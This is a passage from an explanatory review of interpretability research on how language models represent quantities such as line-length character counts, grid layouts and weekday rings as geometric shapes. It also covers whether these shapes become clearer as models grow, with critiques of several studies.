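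Park and colleagues considered memorisation and rejected it, because the model's accuracy rose more slowly than it would if the model could recall any word it had seen once or twice. But an induction circuit doesn't have to work perfectly after one or two examples. Timing is a harder problem for Arditi, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't explain this delay.

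Two later studies argue that the model does more than copy. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a six-by-six grid and measured how straight a path its activations followed from word to word. Straighter paths correlated with higher scores for valid neighbours at 0.99, but this compares averages at only five prompt lengths. The researchers also found that showing the test walk once earlier in the prompt hardly changed the predictions, and took this as evidence against pure copying. But the grid has only 120 possible steps, so a walk of about a thousand words would include each one eight times on average. One more showing would make little difference to a model that copied pairs.

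In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt, using the same 16 words for both. Llama 3.1 8B represented both layouts at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They would have expected copying to produce a blend. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the model's preference 45% of the way from ring to grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and some knowledge of the whole structure operate in parallel.

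In their most striking result, they copied the last word's activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. From layer 26 onwards, this raised the model's scores even for grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt could have shown those pairs, and an induction circuit could have retrieved them before the researchers copied the activation. A normalised version of the energy, their measure of the layout, also rose slightly as the prompt grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a clearer map should have lowered it.

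A better test is whether the model can use the map for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tried this with three Gemma 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2 13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models continued the walk reliably when it was part of their own reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although the layouts in their activations were just as good.

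The researchers then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two rows below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid and generally did worse on larger grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models got over 75% right, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The activations also represented the layout less accurately during the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". This fits Arditi's account well, since a model that continues the walk by copying pairs wouldn't need a map it could use for other tasks.

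OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which can reason in text before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both were released in 2025, so newer models may do better. The Gemini models solved the grid task almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates.

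## Do shapes become clearer as models grow?

Shapes don't reliably become clearer as models grow. The most detailed example from a commercial model is a curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track the length of a line of text. Open models with a few hundred million parameters (adjustable weights) have similar curves, and how regular the curves are can differ a great deal between models of about the same size.

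### Deciding where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a document correctly, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so the model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

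Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks with high probability. In one of their examples, the width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46.

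A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can also read a position on a curve, so this result doesn't show that the counts lie along a line. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages, they needed six components to explain 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form something like a helix, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way.

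The 95% would be weak evidence by itself, since the first six components of a long random walk hold 91% of its variance. The interventions are more convincing. Removing the main components of the count from one early layer made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In the aluminum example, the researchers also replaced the count of 42 with other counts c:

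new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether Haiku broke the line.

The researchers had first found the character count with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of ten million features. Ten of these features tracked the count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widened as the count rose. Usually two were active at once, and blending neighbouring features reproduced the 150 averages quite closely. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into nearly the same ranges, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had seen different sparse autoencoders divide the same shape in very different ways.

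### Why use a curve?

A transformer would handle the 150 counts badly if it placed them along a straight line. To distinguish 41 from 42 despite some noise, it would need a minimum gap between neighbours, so the line would be about 150 gaps long. But a transformer rescales activations to a standard length before each step, which leaves only their direction to tell them apart, and the directions of points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is.

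Haiku could also give each character count its own perpendicular direction. That would use 150 dimensions for one quantity, and a slightly wrong estimate would point in a completely different direction from the right one. Haiku's estimates are noisy enough for this to matter. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each count, the predictions were typically off by about five characters.

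A curve in a few dimensions keeps nearby character counts similar and distant ones apart. If each character moves the point 1.2° around a single circle, counts 10 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and are hard to separate. At 6° per character, they are easier to separate, but counts 60 apart land on the same point. Combining three circles, at 1.2°, 3.6° and 6° per character, gives a curve in six dimensions that avoids both problems.

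| Difference in count | Similarity on one slow circle | Similarity on three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
| 40 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

On the three circles, the similarity drops quickly, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and saw it in Haiku's activations, its features and their own probes. Haiku's larger counts are less sharply separated, so its curve is only approximately a set of circles. Even so, pure waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

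The ripples alone don't prove that the model benefits from them, since smooth sequences also produce rippled curves in simple word embeddings. But the current character count isn't written in the text, so Haiku has to compute it. The curve therefore can't come directly from how often the names of different counts appear together, as the ring of months can from the names of months.

### Comparing two curves by rotating one

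Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This amounts to multiplying the number of tokens by about four characters and correcting for long or short tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the line break, so the sum of their outputs curves. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

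Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, at the tokens for earlier line breaks. Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two curves. An attention head gives each earlier token a score:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

Here x is the current token's activation, y is the earlier token's, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the head has learned. In a boundary head, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the two curves were the three circles above and the head's offset were five characters, the score for count i and width k would be

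score ∝ average over the circles of cos(degrees per character × (k − i − 5))

The score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line of text is 50 or 120 characters wide. The method wouldn't work if positions were represented along a straight line, because a matrix can only stretch a straight line. The score would then be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the text line.

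A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances to the end of a line. The first one the researchers describe produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku therefore uses about three heads in the same layer with different offsets, and their combined output follows a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Changing the position on this curve also changed Haiku's line break predictions.

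Near its end, the network represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of directions. A single flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen place with a line break above a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time.

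The researchers also used their account to cause a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew these heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 79% before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and nearly all the disruptive ones looked like code or delimiters.

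This is better evidence than the weekday ring experiments that a model computes with a shape, because the boundary heads' own weights rotate the curve. A boundary head rotates the curve by a fixed amount and checks whether two inputs match. This differs from the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of two inputs.

### What the explanation cost

Gurnee and colleagues made almost no progress at first with probes and swapped activations. They had trained probes for a mixture of position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly, and hadn't expected it to represent line width only at line breaks. They learned which quantities to look for from crosscoder features, but dozens of these were vaguely related to line breaks, and they could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line widths.

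They warn that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and may have limited scope. It works well for a known quantity that researchers can vary in steps, but is hard to apply to a more complex concept whose values nobody can list in advance. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year from fully explaining networks' mechanisms to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

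The researchers also suggest that the mechanism was so clean because Haiku is very good at this task, which is common in its training text. If they are right, a small model trained enough on the task might also have a clear curve.

### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats parts of the experiment on five families of open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and counted how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where the text had one. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

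GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, while Pythia-410m, less than a third of its size, predicted 63.8%. The next table gives results for the models whose curves T-Tech examined.

| Model | Breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
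| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.49 | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

Size does matter among the smaller models in a family. Accuracy nearly doubled from Pythia-160m to Pythia-410m, but the largest Pythia model tested reached only 66%. Accuracy in the Qwen3 models rose from 39% at 0.6 billion parameters to between 61% and 68% in the larger models. But size can't explain why Pythia-160m did better than GPT-2 XL, which is almost ten times as large.

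T-Tech suggests that the difference comes mainly from training data and exposure to formatted text. This is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages, while Pythia's data also included large amounts of code, emails and court opinions. But nobody retrained either model on different text, and the two families differ in other ways, such as how they split text into tokens.

Probe fit doesn't closely follow accuracy. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe fit, although one is much better at the task. Gemma 3 4B comes from a family that predicts line breaks well, yet its count is hard to read with a linear probe. The comparison also lacks a curve for GPT-2 XL, the most interesting case, because T-Tech examined the curve of a model labelled only "GPT-2".

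A second measure is how steadily the point moves around the plane of the first two components as the count rises. The share of steps in the main direction was 99% in Llama 3.1 8B, 98% in Qwen3 8B, and 80% in Gemma 2 9B, which had the best probe fit in the table. In GPT-2 it was 58%, not far from the 50% expected if each step's direction were random. The shares of variance in the table are less informative, since a random walk has 83% of its variance in three components.

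These results are all correlational. They also come from lines of a single width, so the character count and the space remaining always add up to 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In Haiku, the two quantities have separate curves. Failing to separate them might partly explain why the open models' probes worked best between layers 3 and 18, while Haiku's count was already clear after the first two layers.

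Todd and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that three components explained 96.8% of the variance between the average activations for different counts. Removing the main components caused many more line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. An ideal helix fitted the averages with an R² of 0.69. Training the model further on line breaking made the shape only slightly clearer, raising the R² to 0.73.

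### Do large models converge on one geometry?

The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, gives a more general reason to expect clearer shapes in larger models. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was, the more its arrangement of image captions resembled vision models' arrangement of the matching images. If the hypothesis is right, large models should also arrange months, colours or places in similar ways.

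Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images and showed that part of this trend comes from the measurements. Some common measures give two unrelated models a score above zero, and this false similarity grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Larger models have more dimensions, so these measures make them look more alike. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

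To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of the results exceeded became the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction counts any score below the threshold as zero. It reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, a measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, from 0.86 to 0.45. But a measure of whether two models give an input the same ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. The models' representations became more alike in which inputs were close together, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge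 on shared local neighbourhoods.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement isn't only local. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap also generally increased with capability after the same correction. They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models:

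weight = exp(−|log(length in first model / length in second model)| / τ)

With τ at 1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight only to 0.91. With τ at 0.01, the same difference reduces it almost to zero, and even a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37. The trend flattened as You and colleagues made τ smaller. Agreement to within 1% is a demanding standard for two separately trained networks, so the results at small τ show only that exact distances differ.

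This leaves the question about circles mostly open. Two models could agree on the order of the weekdays even if one arranges them in a round ring and the other in a stretched one. The spanning tree can't distinguish a ring from a line, because the shortest set of links connecting seven days on a ring leaves out one of the seven gaps. Two models could also share an irregular arrangement, so agreement doesn't show that a shape is clear. Both studies used general collections of images or videos with text, and neither looked for circles.

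### Can a good model be disordered inside?

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that good performance can hide badly organised representations. They compared small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures but represented them differently. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth. In the trained network, the same parts of the picture were split up and mixed together, which the researchers called a fractured entangled representation.

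They suggested that large models might have the same problem, and that making them larger might not fix it. This is a conjecture, since training a network to draw one picture does little to teach it what skulls have in common. But it is a good reason not to infer an orderly shape from a good score. Inferring a good score from an orderly shape is also unsafe, as GPT-2's calendar rings show.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is far more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, retrained an improved version of an early image network at sizes spanning a factor of 300, and describes it as broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger version has several for particular kinds of car. In a preliminary check of Qwen3 32B, a language model, roughly 90% of the cases had one main job and only 2–4% remained unexplained. (Each neuron's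 positive and negative sides counted separately.)

The essay is informal, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. It is also about neurons, and a neuron that is easy to interpret can cover part of a curve without helping us see the rest. But if Cammarata is right about the effect of size, larger models may simply divide concepts more finely.

### Comparing sizes directly

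The few studies that set out to compare geometry across sizes report mixed effects, and two of them have serious problems.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points can form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so the measure is

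score = ½ × (largest sum − second-largest sum) / (greatest distance between any two points)

A score of zero means a perfect tree. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the typical score of Qwen 2.5 models fell by 0.029 in the general models and rose by 0.035 in the mathematical ones. Scores varied much more among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from 0.43 to 0.63, and even more between layers.

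However, these numbers can't come from the published formula. The researchers say they used ordinary straight-line distances, and with those the formula's highest possible score is 0.29, which it gives for the four corners of a square. All the reported final-layer medians are above 0.4, and the middle-layer medians for the 7-billion-parameter general model are about 0.995. Some other calculation must have produced these scores, so the study is weak evidence about model size or anything else.

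Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four kinds of reasoning, mainly by counting the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. The count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one for legal questions, and by about 20% for code. It hardly changed for science (237 to 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics.

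Three of the eight values are exactly 501, which suggests that the software stopped counting there. If so, the true count for mathematics could have changed a great deal without affecting the reported value. The code test had only 164 problems, and 164 points can't span more than 163 dimensions, so code was bound to look compact. The measure also used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The two models came from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

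Two other studies cover only a narrow range of sizes but look at actual shapes. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) plots last-layer activations during addition and reports that Qwen3 8B closely resembles Qwen3 4B, while Gemma 3 4B has a slightly different overall curve. This comparison is by eye, but it fits the other signs that model family matters more than size. The paper also describes a model trained specially for arithmetic. An earlier checkpoint had continuous bridges between clusters of digits, while the fully trained version had more isolated clusters, so more training can break a continuous shape into separate pieces.

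*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) compares how models and people arrange colours, pitches, tastes and emotions. The match was clearest in Llama 3 8B for colour, Qwen3 4B for pitch and Gemma 7B for emotion. It was weak in early layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again near the end. Two models compared at the same layer could therefore seem to differ in how clear the shape is when they differ only in where it peaks.

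### Which sizes have researchers examined?

Most of the causal evidence comes from models with six to eight billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the number helix in three models of this size, and in each model it outperformed their other substitutes at most settings. Feucht and colleagues traced calendar sums in only one model. The table lists the main circles and curves by model size, including those from earlier sections.

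| Parameters | Models | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.4 billion | GPT-2, Pythia | Rings of weekdays and months, character-count curves |
| 1.5–4 billion | GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | Rings of weekdays and months, circles of dates |
| 6–9 billion | GPT-J, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Calendar rings, number helices, character-count curves |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | Stacked circles of weekdays |
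| About 100 billion | Mistral Large 2 and others | Spheres of the night sky |

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it has no place in the table.

Circles and spheres exist in models with 70 billion parameters or more, although the evidence for the spheres comes mostly from linear readouts.

The table doesn't show a trend in clarity, because researchers measured different concepts with different methods. The weekday ring comes closest to a fair comparison. GPT-2 already has it, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B react more unevenly to movement around it and can do weekday arithmetic. The difference is in how the rest of the network responds to the day, although these models differ in training data as well as size.

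Nobody appears to have measured the same circle in the same way across a whole family of models, from the smallest to 70 billion parameters or more. The Pythia models would allow such a test up to 12 billion parameters, because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. T-Tech did a very small version of this test by probing two Pythia models, and the count was no easier to read from the larger one.
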